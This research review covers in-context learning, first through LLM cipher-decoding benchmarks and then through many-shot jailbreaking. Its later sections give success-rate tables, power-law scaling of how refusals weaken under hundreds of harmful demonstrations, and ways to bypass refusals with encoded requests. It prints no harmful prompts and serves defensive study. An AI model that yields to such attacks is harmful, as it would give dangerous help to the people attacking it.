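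and the model had to supply $m_{n+1}$. Every pair is in effect a demonstration one letter long. Each prompt had its own random key, one of the $26! \approx 4 \times 10^{26}$ ways to reorder the alphabet, so the model could not get by on keys it remembered from training.

One comparison program looks up each letter in the earlier pairs and leaves a blank if the letter has not appeared. The other fills the blank with the most common English letter it has not yet used. As the number of pairs grew, the model's accuracy rose about as fast as the programs' and was slightly higher.

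That is close to the best possible use of the examples, though it takes only modest skill. If a letter has already appeared, the model only has to find its answer in the prompt. No example can settle the answer for a new letter, so the model's small lead over the programs must come from better guesses. Unlike the programs, the model could draw on the fact that the prompt spells out real English, in which "e" is likely to follow "t" and "h".

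Korrapati and colleagues also tried the Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet by an amount that depends on its position. A keyword sets the shifts, which repeat when the keyword runs out. A model trained on 32-letter keywords reached 100% once it had 32 pairs, enough for every shift to appear once. With fewer pairs, it beat the comparison programs on English text but only matched the letter-frequency program on random letters, so its lead evidently came from what it had learned about English.

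Without retraining, the model eventually did well on a new keyword length of 16 letters, but it needed 32 pairs, twice as many as the task requires. With 20 letters it stayed near chance however many pairs it saw. Both results make sense if the model had learned to copy the shift from 32 places back, which works for a 16-letter keyword but not a 20-letter one, because 32 is a multiple of 16 but not of 20. Another model, trained on keywords of 4 to 32 letters, levelled off at about 70% even with 1,535 pairs. A program that tries each length in turn needed only 32 pairs.

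These models learned a kind of rule in training and took the key from the prompt. When the kind of rule changed, even slightly, more examples did not help. (Korrapati and colleagues suggest that a larger model or longer training might do better.)

### Familiar rules and new ones

Large general-purpose models show a similar pattern. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) encrypted or encoded each of 501 harmless texts in nine ways and asked models to recover the originals. They tested six models first without examples and then with nine examples, one for each method, so only one example was relevant to each text.

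The table gives the percentage of texts that five of the models recovered exactly, without and then with examples. The Caesar cipher used here shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, and Atbash reverses the alphabet.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Mistral Large | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | 98 → 99 | 66 → 90 | 41 → 58 | 1 → 8 | 3 → 4 |
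| Atbash | 92 → 90 | 12 → 17 | 18 → 28 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Morse code | 96 → 95 | 81 → 86 | 42 → 56 | 9 → 14 | 0 → 0 |
| Vigenère | 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 3 |

On the other five methods, no model scored above 1%, with or without examples. Examples helped most when a model already had some ability with the method and still had room to improve.

One example raised GPT-4o's score on the Caesar cipher by 24 points. Recognition of a familiar cipher explains this gain better than learning the mapping from the example, which is how Maskey and colleagues interpret it. Atbash is just as regular, but one example of it raised GPT-4o's score by only 5 points. The examples also made the models better at naming the method. On a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1, GPT-4o rose from 0.43 to 0.69 and Claude from 0.37 to 0.66. A model that knows several ciphers from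 training benefits from an example that shows which one to use, a process called task retrieval.

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) stated the shift in every prompt, so the model did not have to recognise it. Without examples, GPT-4o decoded all the English texts with a shift of 3, the most common version online, but only 80% with a shift of 6 and 68% with a shift of 9, although the arithmetic is equally easy for each. On nonsense words it scored 28%, 40% and 32%, so the advantage of the familiar shift disappeared. There were only 25 texts of each kind, so each text is worth four percentage points, but the fall from 100% to 28% is far too large to be noise. GPT-4o was apparently relying on familiar words as well as a familiar rule.

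Li, Pei and colleagues found the same reliance in *CipherBank* (2025), a test built from 262 texts and nine ciphers. Models often gave a synonym of the right word, which letter-by-letter decoding could not produce. When the researchers added noise to 40 of the most predictable texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59% to 25%, and the score of OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 24% to 6%.

Familiar words can also make a transformation harder to follow. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested whether models could follow a game's rules over several moves after the researchers renamed everything in them. Performance fell only mildly. Ordinary dictionary words were the hardest replacements, harder than random strings or labels such as "term1", presumably because their usual meanings conflicted with the rules. Fang and colleagues'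 ciphers also replaced real words with other real words, so some of the difficulty in their test may have come from the replacements' usual meanings.

### How much of the key the examples cover

One matched pair of letters gives away the whole key of a Caesar cipher. An arbitrary substitution requires 25 different pairs, and examples tend to repeat letters that have already appeared. If all letters are equally common, the chance that the next one has appeared among $n$ earlier pairs is

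$$1 - \left(\tfrac{25}{26}\right)^n$$

which comes to 64% after 26 pairs, 86% after 50 and 98% after 100. Korrapati and colleagues' model duly needed more pairs on random letters than on English, where a few common letters make up most of the text.

Adding more examples is of limited use if they all leave the rule ambiguous in the same way. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous examples with ones that identify the rule. Two Qwen models did better with the latter, and the difference generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

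When the transformation is a whole language, the main problem is covering enough of it in the prompt. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can learn a language from a prompt. Real languages that are new to a model usually lack the dictionaries and test sets needed to study this properly, so the team disguised ten well-documented languages, including German, Turkish and Telugu. They swapped each language's letters, vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants, and presented it to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 under an invented name, as a newly discovered language. Depending on the trial, the prompt also contained dictionary entries, three translated passages and notes on grammar.

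The design fails if the model can decipher the disguised text. To check, Bafna and colleagues gave 150 passages in five of the languages to GPT-5.1 and explicitly told it to decipher them. It had to guess the underlying language and then the type of cipher, recover the original text, and translate it into English.

It failed at every stage. It usually misidentified Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French as English. It often recognised Polish, but its attempts to recover the original text were close to random in all five languages. Its English translations averaged 36 on chrF, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. Translating the disguised text directly with the same materials scored 42, and translating the undisguised text scored 61.

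Bafna and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of possible keys. Without the key, a codebreaker has to work from letter frequencies, which takes much more text than one prompt contains. The outputs suggest a second reason. The model often translated the English meanings in the dictionary entries into whichever language it had guessed, which produced something that looked like a source text without decoding any letters. When the researchers removed the dictionary, the output was unrelated to the passage.

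The prompts always included a glossary of proper names, which may have helped the model decode the text. Where a name has the same spelling in English and the hidden language, its two forms would reveal several letters at once. GPT-5.1 evidently did not use this clue. Bafna and colleagues allow that a model with more text, special training or better instructions might succeed.

Dictionary coverage made the biggest difference to translation into English. When the researchers replaced their ordinary dictionaries with one that covered almost every word form, scores for German rose by more than 10 points on xCOMET, which measures whether the meaning is right. The example passages mostly helped with the words they contained. Even so, learning a language this way worked badly. With the ordinary dictionaries and all the other materials, an AI judge gave the worst possible mark to 88% of translations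 into English and 99% of translations out of English.

### Having the key and using it

Even examples that cover every letter of the alphabet are not enough if the model can't apply the key. Musawi and Lu gave GPT-4o 50 such examples for shifts of 6, 9 and 12, and told it to output only the answer. With the examples, the share of wrong characters rose from 55% to 58% in decoding and from 30% to 40% in encoding.

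The examples could add little because the prompt already stated the shift. GPT-4o had trouble applying the rule. In another version, Musawi and Lu asked it to write a table of all the letter substitutions before answering. The table was almost always perfect, but the final text was right only 10% of the time with a shift of 6 and 2% with a shift of 9. GPT-4o did much better when it could work in ordinary prose. In the decoding task, it then spelled out each letter's substitution in turn, which is how it reached the 80% and 68% above.

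Even a small error rate per character makes a long text hard to get exactly right. If a model gets each character right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets a text of $n$ characters entirely right with probability $p^n$. The texts in *CipherBank* average 134 characters. At 99% accuracy per character, a model would get only 26% of them exactly right, and at 99.9% it would get 87%. A model with a low exact-match score may therefore know the rule but make occasional errors. Most models in *CipherBank* scored lower on long texts than on short ones. The score of o1-mini fell from 34% to 17%, but that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, going from 49% to 48%.

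Ciphers whose rule varies from letter to letter were harder still. Every prompt in *CipherBank* included three examples of the right cipher, but the highest score on Vigenère was 7.3%, by OpenAI's o1, which got 79% on Atbash.

Examples can sometimes help a model apply what it has already worked out. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models built an internal map of an unfamiliar set of relations from the text in the prompt. The map was equally good however many demonstrations followed, but the models' answers improved with more of them. The demonstrations seem to have taught the models to use the map. They didn't similarly help GPT-4o use its letter tables, perhaps because it was told to give only the answer and so couldn't write out its working.

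### How tokens split the text

Fang and colleagues replaced whole tokens, so their cipher did not change the boundaries between tokens. A letter cipher turns common words into strings that are rare in the model's training data, and the tokeniser splits these into small pieces. Maskey and colleagues found that, with GPT-4's tokeniser, the Caesar cipher made texts 2.5 times as long in tokens and Morse code made them 6.9 times as long.

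Maskey and colleagues count this inflation among the causes of failure, but it predicts the scores poorly. Vigenère lengthens text slightly less than Caesar does, and models almost never solved it. Morse lengthens text far more, but three of the models handled it fairly well. Bacon's cipher lengthens text by a factor of 7.9, about as much as Morse, and no model solved it. The researchers attribute the difference between Morse and Bacon's cipher to the amount of Morse in training text, which again makes familiarity the stronger factor.

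A more direct test in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Models had to predict what a program would do after its keywords were replaced with strange symbols. If the problem were that symbols were split into several tokens, using single-token symbols should have helped. Instead, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 8.4% to 7.0%, or from 21.8% to 19.3% when it reasoned first.

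Splitting probably still does some harm. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that typing errors reduced accuracy on reasoning questions, while inserting filler words mostly did not. Step-by-step reasoning gave no protection. Keyboard errors lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 14.7 points in its thinking mode, 1.6 times the drop with reasoning turned off.

### What examples do for reasoning models

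Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which GPT-4o could not do when it had to answer at once. Given the same single relevant example, o4-mini recovered 88% of Maskey and colleagues' Atbash texts, while GPT-4o recovered 17%. Maskey and colleagues ran o4-mini only with examples, so it is unknown how much the example contributed. The main *CipherBank* scores have the same limitation because they all come from prompts with three examples.

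In one *CipherBank* comparison, Li and colleagues kept the three examples and added the name of the cipher. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini gained 31.8 and 14.5 points, while two ordinary chat models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of Google's Gemini models, gained 5.3 and 2.0. The reasoning models could evidently carry out many of these procedures but had not recognised them from the examples. The chat models' small gains are consistent with trouble carrying out the procedures, although Claude already had the highest score of all, at 45%.

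Long reasoning also introduced errors. Li and colleagues attribute reasoning models' failures on some of the easier texts to overanalysis. Musawi and Lu noticed that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 kept flagging correct decodings of nonsense words as possible mistakes because the result wasn't English. QwQ often reached its token limit before it gave an answer.

Outside cryptography, how much examples help depends on what the model can't do without them. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) reports that removing the examples cut GPT-4o's score on one problem-solving task from 89% to 5%, and that reasoning models were less affected. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that four examples improved text classification more in small models than in large ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that when strong models solved problems step by step, worked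 examples mainly fixed the format of the answer, and prompts without examples usually did as well or better.

Examples can also make a model perform worse. In one set of tests in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 93.6% with no demonstrations and no more than 85.6% on average in any of five conditions that included them. Qwen2.5-72B improved from 89.1% to at least 99% in four of the five. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) describes a setting in which replacing random examples with ones retrieved from the training problems cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer retrieved examples, to keep the prompt within its original length, brought accuracy back to about 68%. Prompt length was probably the main cause, though the researchers also found that examples could distract a model from the question.

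### The historical ciphers of autumn 2026

Most of the models in these benchmarks date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can decipher. As late as September 2025, *ALICE* (2025), which introduced a specialised network for substitution ciphers, showed GPT-5 failing at cryptogram puzzles. In one example it dropped a letter to make a word fit, and in another it thought at length and gave no answer. By July 2026, *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) found that leading models solved a large majority of its easier tasks, which involve breaking modern ciphers with known weaknesses. Their failures on these tasks came more often from implementation than from analysis. On the harder tasks, they found some previously unknown attacks.

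In autumn 2026, people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*. Carter Church, an engineer with no codebreaking experience, used GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, and told AFP that what AI mostly brings is persistence.

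Church supplied no worked examples. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* describes a single prompt and a low-resolution scan of about 1,300 signs, 155 of them distinct. Common letters had several interchangeable signs, which defeats a simple frequency count. The model found some known pairs of signs and meanings itself, in a historian's partial key that it came across while searching the web and that nobody had linked to this letter. The key covered 33 signs, which made up about a third of the text.

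It then had to work out the rest. Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) adds that the model helped to build a computer program for the remaining signs, some of which stood for whole French words. The model ran for about six hours. If the glossary of names worked as it appears to have, GPT-5.1 also had known pairs in the *RASHID* test, but it made no progress. Astra is a stronger model, and it also had hours to test guesses, tools to test them with and a clear instruction to break the code. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

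Multiple steps are also less of an obstacle than they were. Hackaday's *World War I Coded Message Appears Cracked, Finally* (2026) reports that Astra apparently solved a German message of November 1918 whose cipher replaces each letter with a pair of letters, then rearranges the resulting letters. The message seems to have used a keyword that codebreakers already knew from December 1918, and the decoded text matches the recorded position of a British ship. But Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to stay unsolved for years because too little related material survives.

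### Refusals and encoded text

Models that learned to refuse harmful requests in ordinary text have not always refused them in encoded text. Defences against encoded requests are harder to test than usual because a model that can't read a harmful request won't answer it, and so looks safe. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) therefore first measures how well models read harmless encoded text, then limits its safety analysis to encodings for which it can measure that ability. Such results need updating with each generation of models, because a refusal rate that reflects poor reading will not last as models get better at reading encoded text.

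Exact decryption is too strict a measure of how much a model understands. In one of Maskey and colleagues' harmless texts, GPT-4o mini turned the opening "Patients with hypertension" into "patience with your expectations" and a later "their" into "your", but got the rest of the sentence right. Exact match counts this as a failure, although the model plainly understood most of the sentence. Maskey and colleagues therefore argue that safeguards should cover text a model only partly understands. In their view, an evaluation should reward a model for decoding harmless text well and harmful text badly.

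Maskey and colleagues list several possible defences but test none of them. These include filters for unusual-looking input, separate models that screen requests and answers, and further safety training. All of them may make a model less useful. A filter for unusual text, for instance, blocks most enciphered messages, including harmless ones. The study used only harmless texts. Maskey and colleagues also observe that newer reasoning models, which decode better, include safety considerations in their reasoning when they handle adversarial input, so better decoding need not make a model less safe.

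## How refusal weakens as unsafe examples accumulate

Many-shot jailbreaking uses examples of unsafe compliance written in plain text, without a cipher. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how the effect grows with the number of examples, mostly on Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023.

Earlier attempts used only a few examples because prompts had little room for more. The context window is the amount of text a model can process at once. During 2023, it grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million, so an attacker could supply hundreds of demonstrations.

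### Three tests and a classifier

The first of the three tests used requests that a model should refuse. Anil and colleagues generated about 10,000 of them from the usage policies of large AI companies and checked 200 in each category by hand. The second test used yes/no questions about personality, and the attack succeeded if the model answered as a psychopath or a narcissist would. The third used 568 harmless questions, such as whether the model knew anything about Cantonese opera, and the attack succeeded if the model insulted the user.

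Only the first test measures refusal directly. In the third test, a model has no reason to refuse a question about opera, so the examples only have to change how politely it answers. The personality test resembles the film-review label experiments because the model has two possible answers and the examples show which kind to give.

To count the harmful answers in the first test, the team used Claude 2.0 as a refusal classifier, which sorts answers into refusals and potentially harmful replies. Its prompt included about 12 hand-labelled examples. The classifier was right about 98% of the time on 2,000 answers that people had labelled. In the insult test, the team also used Claude 2.0 to check whether each reply contained anything rude.

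### From no effect to most requests

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully, by category.

| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
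| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The rates in the first three rows are effectively zero. The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/256, so 0.4% probably means one answer out of 256, and a classifier that is wrong 2% of the time could produce that by mistake. The average over the four categories then rises from 2% at 16 demonstrations to 29% at 64 and 59% at 205.

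Anil and colleagues summarise their results on Claude 2.0 as no effect with 5 demonstrations and a consistent effect with 256. The claim about 5 demonstrations holds for harmful requests but not for insults, where the rate of insulting responses passed 50% at about 8 demonstrations and 90% at 256. The number of demonstrations needed to change a model's behaviour evidently depends on the behaviour.

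The researchers saw no plateau in the overall rate of harmful answers, even with their longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. If those prompts held 205 demonstrations, each demonstration averaged about 340 tokens. A 4,000-token window would have held about a dozen, too few to have much effect on Claude 2.0. The longer window created the problem without any change to the model's safety training.

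The team also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on the personality questions. All five models gave the psychopathic answer almost every time once the prompt had more than about 128 demonstrations, so the effect was not limited to one company's training. However, a yes/no answer about personality doesn't help anyone do harm, so these results are weaker evidence about how models respond to dangerous requests.

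Another group within the team repeated the main test with its own code, using 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer to 31% of the requests. The average in the table with 128 demonstrations is 46%, while the best method previously tested on Claude 2.0 reached 2%. The researchers suspect that 31% is an underestimate, because some HarmBench categories have few distinct requests, so the prompts contained few examples of those kinds.

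### The fitted law

Anil and colleagues also measured the NLL of particular harmful answers, averaged over many requests. On every test, it fell with the number of demonstrations $n$ according to a power law:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

With one demonstration, $n^{-\alpha}$ equals 1 and the NLL is $C + K$, so $C$ sets how far above $K$ the NLL starts. As demonstrations are added, the NLL falls toward $K$ but never reaches it. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls.

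If $K$ is zero, taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

$$\ln \text{NLL} = \ln C - \alpha \ln n$$

On a log-log plot, where equal distances along an axis represent equal ratios, $\ln C$ is the line's intercept and $\alpha$ is the steepness of its downward slope. If $K$ is above zero, the line levels off.

The number of demonstrations needed to bring the NLL down to a chosen target $T$ is

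$$n = \left(\frac{C}{T - K}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The invented numbers below show how much each term matters. The target is an NLL of 1, which means a probability of 37% for a single answer.

| | NLL at 1 | NLL at 100 | NLL at 400 | NLL at 10,000 | Demonstrations to reach NLL 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 10, α = 0.5, K = 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 |
| C doubled to 20 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 400 |
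| α halved to 0.25 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1 | 10,000 |
| K raised to 2 | 12 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | Never |

Doubling $C$, which sets the intercept, makes the attacker write four times as many examples, while halving the slope $\alpha$ makes it a hundred times as many. A high enough floor stops the attack however many examples the attacker writes. Anil and colleagues therefore want defences that flatten the slope or raise the floor, but in their experiments, further safety training mainly raised the intercept.

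A higher intercept can still help a lot when the slope is shallow. Doubling $C$ multiplies the number of demonstrations an attacker needs by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 but about 1,000 when $\alpha$ is 0.1. Anil and colleagues accept that raising the intercept might be enough for a model with a limited context window, but they worry that an attacker could lower it again by other means.

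The law also has a gap at the start. At $n = 0$ the formula gives infinity, so it cannot describe a prompt with no demonstrations, although researchers often treat the intercept as a measure of how safe a model is without any. An appendix offers a variant that avoids this:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n_c$ is roughly the number of demonstrations at which the decline begins. With $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $K = 0$ and $n_c = 10$, the NLL is 10 with no demonstrations, 7.1 with ten and 1.0 with 1,000. This version fitted the personality data well even for short prompts, though the team notes that it may fit better simply because it has one more adjustable parameter.

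### Why measure probabilities as well as answers?

The NLL of a harmful answer can fall while the measured success rate stays at zero. If the probability of a harmful answer rises from one in a billion to one in a million and then to one in a thousand, the NLL falls from 20.7 to 13.8 to 6.9, but 200 sampled answers at each stage will most likely all be refusals. A tester who plots the NLL can therefore see the trend before the model produces a harmful answer.

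The first rows of the Claude 2.0 table are a real example of this. The success rate hardly changes up to 8 demonstrations, but the NLLs for the same categories follow the power law from the first demonstration on. NLLs also take little compute to collect. When a model processes a prompt with 100 demonstrations, it assigns a probability to each answer given the text before it, so a single pass gives an NLL for each number of preceding demonstrations.

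A given NLL does not correspond to any particular success rate, because it measures the probability of one exact answer, and a model can word a harmful answer in many other ways. For Claude 2.0, the NLLs on the harmful requests lay between roughly 400 and 560 nats. Even the lower figure means a probability of about 1 in $10^{174}$, yet with 64 demonstrations the model gave harmful answers to between 14% and 37% of requests. From 1 to 64 demonstrations, the NLL fell by less than a third.

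Even a model that always complied could not predict a long answer word for word, so its NLL would have a floor well above zero. A high $K$ therefore indicates safety only if the answers are short, such as yes or no, or if $K$ is higher than it would be for a fully compliant model.

Some of the decline in negative log-likelihood (NLL) may come from the style and length of the demonstrated answers. These are presumably similar across the demonstrations, and a model that picks them up will assign the next answer a higher probability even if it is no less likely to refuse. Measuring both the attack success rate and the NLL is safer than relying on either alone.

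### The same curve on harmless tasks

If many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning, performance on harmless tasks should also follow a power law in the number of examples. Anil and colleagues tested this on six sets of questions about logic, trivia and common sense, using the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0. The negative log-likelihood of the right answers again fell as a power law. Anthropic calls the curves for harmless tasks and jailbreaking strikingly similar in *Many-shot jailbreaking*, its summary for general readers.

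The similarity is only suggestive, because many different processes can produce a power law. To show how one might arise, the team analysed a toy model in which one component averages the information from all the demonstrations. As demonstrations are added, the random differences between them gradually cancel out, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, which means $\alpha = 1$.

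A gap of $1/n$ closes far too fast to match the results for harmful requests. It shrinks by three-quarters between the first demonstration and the fourth, whereas the attack's success rate against Claude 2.0 had not begun to rise at 4 demonstrations and was still rising at 205. The toy model shows that a simple mechanism can produce a power law, but Anil and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether real models contain anything like it.

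### Larger models

Anil and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. The researchers found this worrying because the next generation of models would be larger.

An appendix makes the picture less simple. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, the team fitted a law with separate terms for the number of demonstrations $n$ and the number of weights $N$:

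$$\text{NLL}(n, N) = C_n\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha_n} + C_N\left(1 + \frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha_N}$$

The first term is the same for models of every size. A larger model has a lower second term, which acts as its floor, so it starts ahead but gains no more from each example than a smaller one. This law fitted two harmless tasks, school maths problems and questions that invite common misconceptions, but not the psychopathy questions.

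Larger models learn faster from examples on some tasks but not on others. In the cipher experiments, for example, size made little difference to the gain from a fixed key. A larger model may also have had better refusal training, which would raise its intercept, so a steeper slope alone is not enough to tell which of two models is safer at a given prompt length.

### What a cure might cost

Anil and colleagues argue that if harmful and harmless examples change a model through the same internal mechanism, it may be difficult to protect models without damaging in-context learning. Shortening the context window would work, but users could no longer include the long documents and long lists of examples that the window was meant for.

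Lists of examples can be valuable. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on predicting the properties of molecules. It reports that, for three flagship models, 1,000 examples improved the correlation with the true values by about 18 points out of 100 compared with no examples. But across all nine models, 60 examples did slightly worse than none, and for one of the three properties, even 1,000 examples lowered the average.

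Safety work also depends on models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) applies in-context learning to detecting illicit promotion, and several open models improved steadily up to 32 examples and then levelled off. The refusal classifier that counted Claude 2.0's harmful answers was Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with a dozen examples, and it could not have done this if it ignored demonstrations.

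Even if a model learns from harmful and harmless examples through the same mechanism, it could in principle keep learning from examples in general but treat harmful answers as an exception, much as it follows most instructions but refuses some. The slope of the power law would then be flat for harmful answers and remain steep for the rest. Anil and colleagues did not achieve this with the training methods they tried, and they leave open whether a more substantial change to training would.

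### Newer models

Claude 2.0 and the models tested with it are out of date. The most direct recent figures come from *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests seven models that accept both images and text, and explains the effect as Bayesian updating. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for text prompts with up to 12 harmful demonstrations.

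| Model | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8 | 29.2 | 35.7 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 19.3 | 37.6 | 40.1 | 50.5 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21.6 | 43.5 | 50.2 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 20.8 | 40.6 | 49.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.5 | 43.5 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 29.6 | 46.2 | 57.6 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.0 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 71.6 |

Every model became less safe with each increase in the number of examples. Their higher starting rates make them look far worse than Claude 2.0, which barely reacted to 8 demonstrations. They already gave harmful answers 11% to 37% of the time without any examples, so any increase in the likelihood of such answers immediately raised the rate. Claude 2.0 started near zero, where the same increase would have been visible only in the NLL.

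Zhang and colleagues also altered the examples to make them more effective, so the figures do not isolate the effect of plain demonstrations. The largest change in every row is from 0 to 4 examples, but that step introduces both the examples and the alterations. The step from 4 to 12 better isolates the effect of the number of examples, and over that range GPT-5.4's rate still rose by 18 points.

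The Qwen models give a rough check on the effect of size. The two larger models were safer at almost every point in the table, but going from 0 to 12 demonstrations raised their odds of a harmful answer about sixfold, compared with about fourfold for the two smaller models. This is consistent with the steeper slopes in the Claude 2.0 family, although odds based on success rates are not the same measure as NLL.

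By contrast, GPT-5.4 produced no harmful answers in a control experiment in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026), which gave it a handful of unsafe examples as plain questions and answers. Polyakov and Kuznetsov take this as evidence that developers have hardened leading models against plain examples. But each condition had 50 attempts spread over only five requests, so a true rate of several percent could have gone unnoticed. More importantly, Claude 2.0 also resisted a handful of plain examples on harmful requests. GPT-5.4's zero result with so few examples may reflect a higher intercept, and it doesn't show what the model would do with 200 examples.

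The choice of judge can also greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored the same attack in two ways on three open models. Its average success rate was 96.0% when a program looked for keywords and 2.7% when a language model graded the answers against a detailed standard. The number of attempts allowed for each request also affected the results. Differences of 20 or 30 points between studies with different judges therefore mean little, and comparisons within one study, such as along a row of the table above, are more reliable.

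Developers' own figures suggest that models are getting better at resisting jailbreaks in general. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers around its models, so an attack the model does not refuse may still fail in the finished product.

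Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that every leading model could still be jailbroken, but that the time needed for some had grown from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. He attributed the improvement to investment in safeguards, because more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

Neither set of figures is specific to many-shot prompts. There appears to be no public measurement of how the leading models of late 2026 respond to hundreds of plain unsafe examples. Without measurements at many prompt lengths, nobody outside the companies can tell whether their defences have flattened the slope of the curve or only raised its intercept.

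Every added demonstration also makes the prompt longer, so even a complete curve would not separate the effect of the unsafe examples from the effect of length. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that refusals can weaken in long prompts even when the added text is entirely harmless, so some of the decline that Anil and colleagues measured may come from length alone.

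## Whether the examples' content or the prompt's length does the damage

Most many-shot experiments add examples without shortening them, so they can't separate the effect of content from the effect of length. Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger (2024), in *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models*, tested six small open models on Italian examples of unsafe answers. On average, the models answered unsafely 68% of the time after one example and 84% after 32. These results don't show how much of the 16-point rise came from the examples' content and how much from the longer prompt.

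Prompt length can also hide an effect. The smallest model, Gemma 2B, gave fewer unsafe answers when the prompt grew to 32 examples. Pernisi and colleagues read its answers and found nonsense, which their classifier had counted as safe.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that negative log-likelihood (NLL) tends to fall as a prompt gets longer. A smooth power law in NLL could therefore result from either the examples' content or the prompt's length.

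### What each cause predicts

Researchers can separate the effect of the examples' content from that of the prompt's length by varying the number of examples at a fixed total length, or by replacing harmful examples with harmless ones. The table shows the expected results of these changes and two related ones.

| Change to the prompt | If only length matters | If the model learns from the harmful examples |
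|---|---|---|
| More but shorter harmful examples, same total length | No change | More harmful answers |
| Harmless examples in place of harmful ones, same length | No change | Fewer harmful answers |
| Harmless examples added to the harmful ones | The same effect as any other extra text | No change, or fewer harmful answers |
| The same examples in a different order | No change | Possibly a change |

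The "fewer" in the third row comes from Zhang and colleagues' Bayesian account, in which each harmless example is evidence that the assistant behaves safely.

A third possibility is that a model might learn from any helpful answer, harmless or not, that the assistant in this prompt does whatever the user asks. Harmless examples would then weaken refusals through what they teach the model, rather than by making the prompt longer.

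### The case for length

Kim and colleagues tried both controls on open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They varied the number of examples at a fixed prompt length by using 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones (1,024 according to a table in their appendix). They varied the content by replacing some or all of the harmful examples with harmless material. They tested 50 harmful requests that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o all refused when the prompt contained no examples, and ran every condition with five random orderings of the examples.

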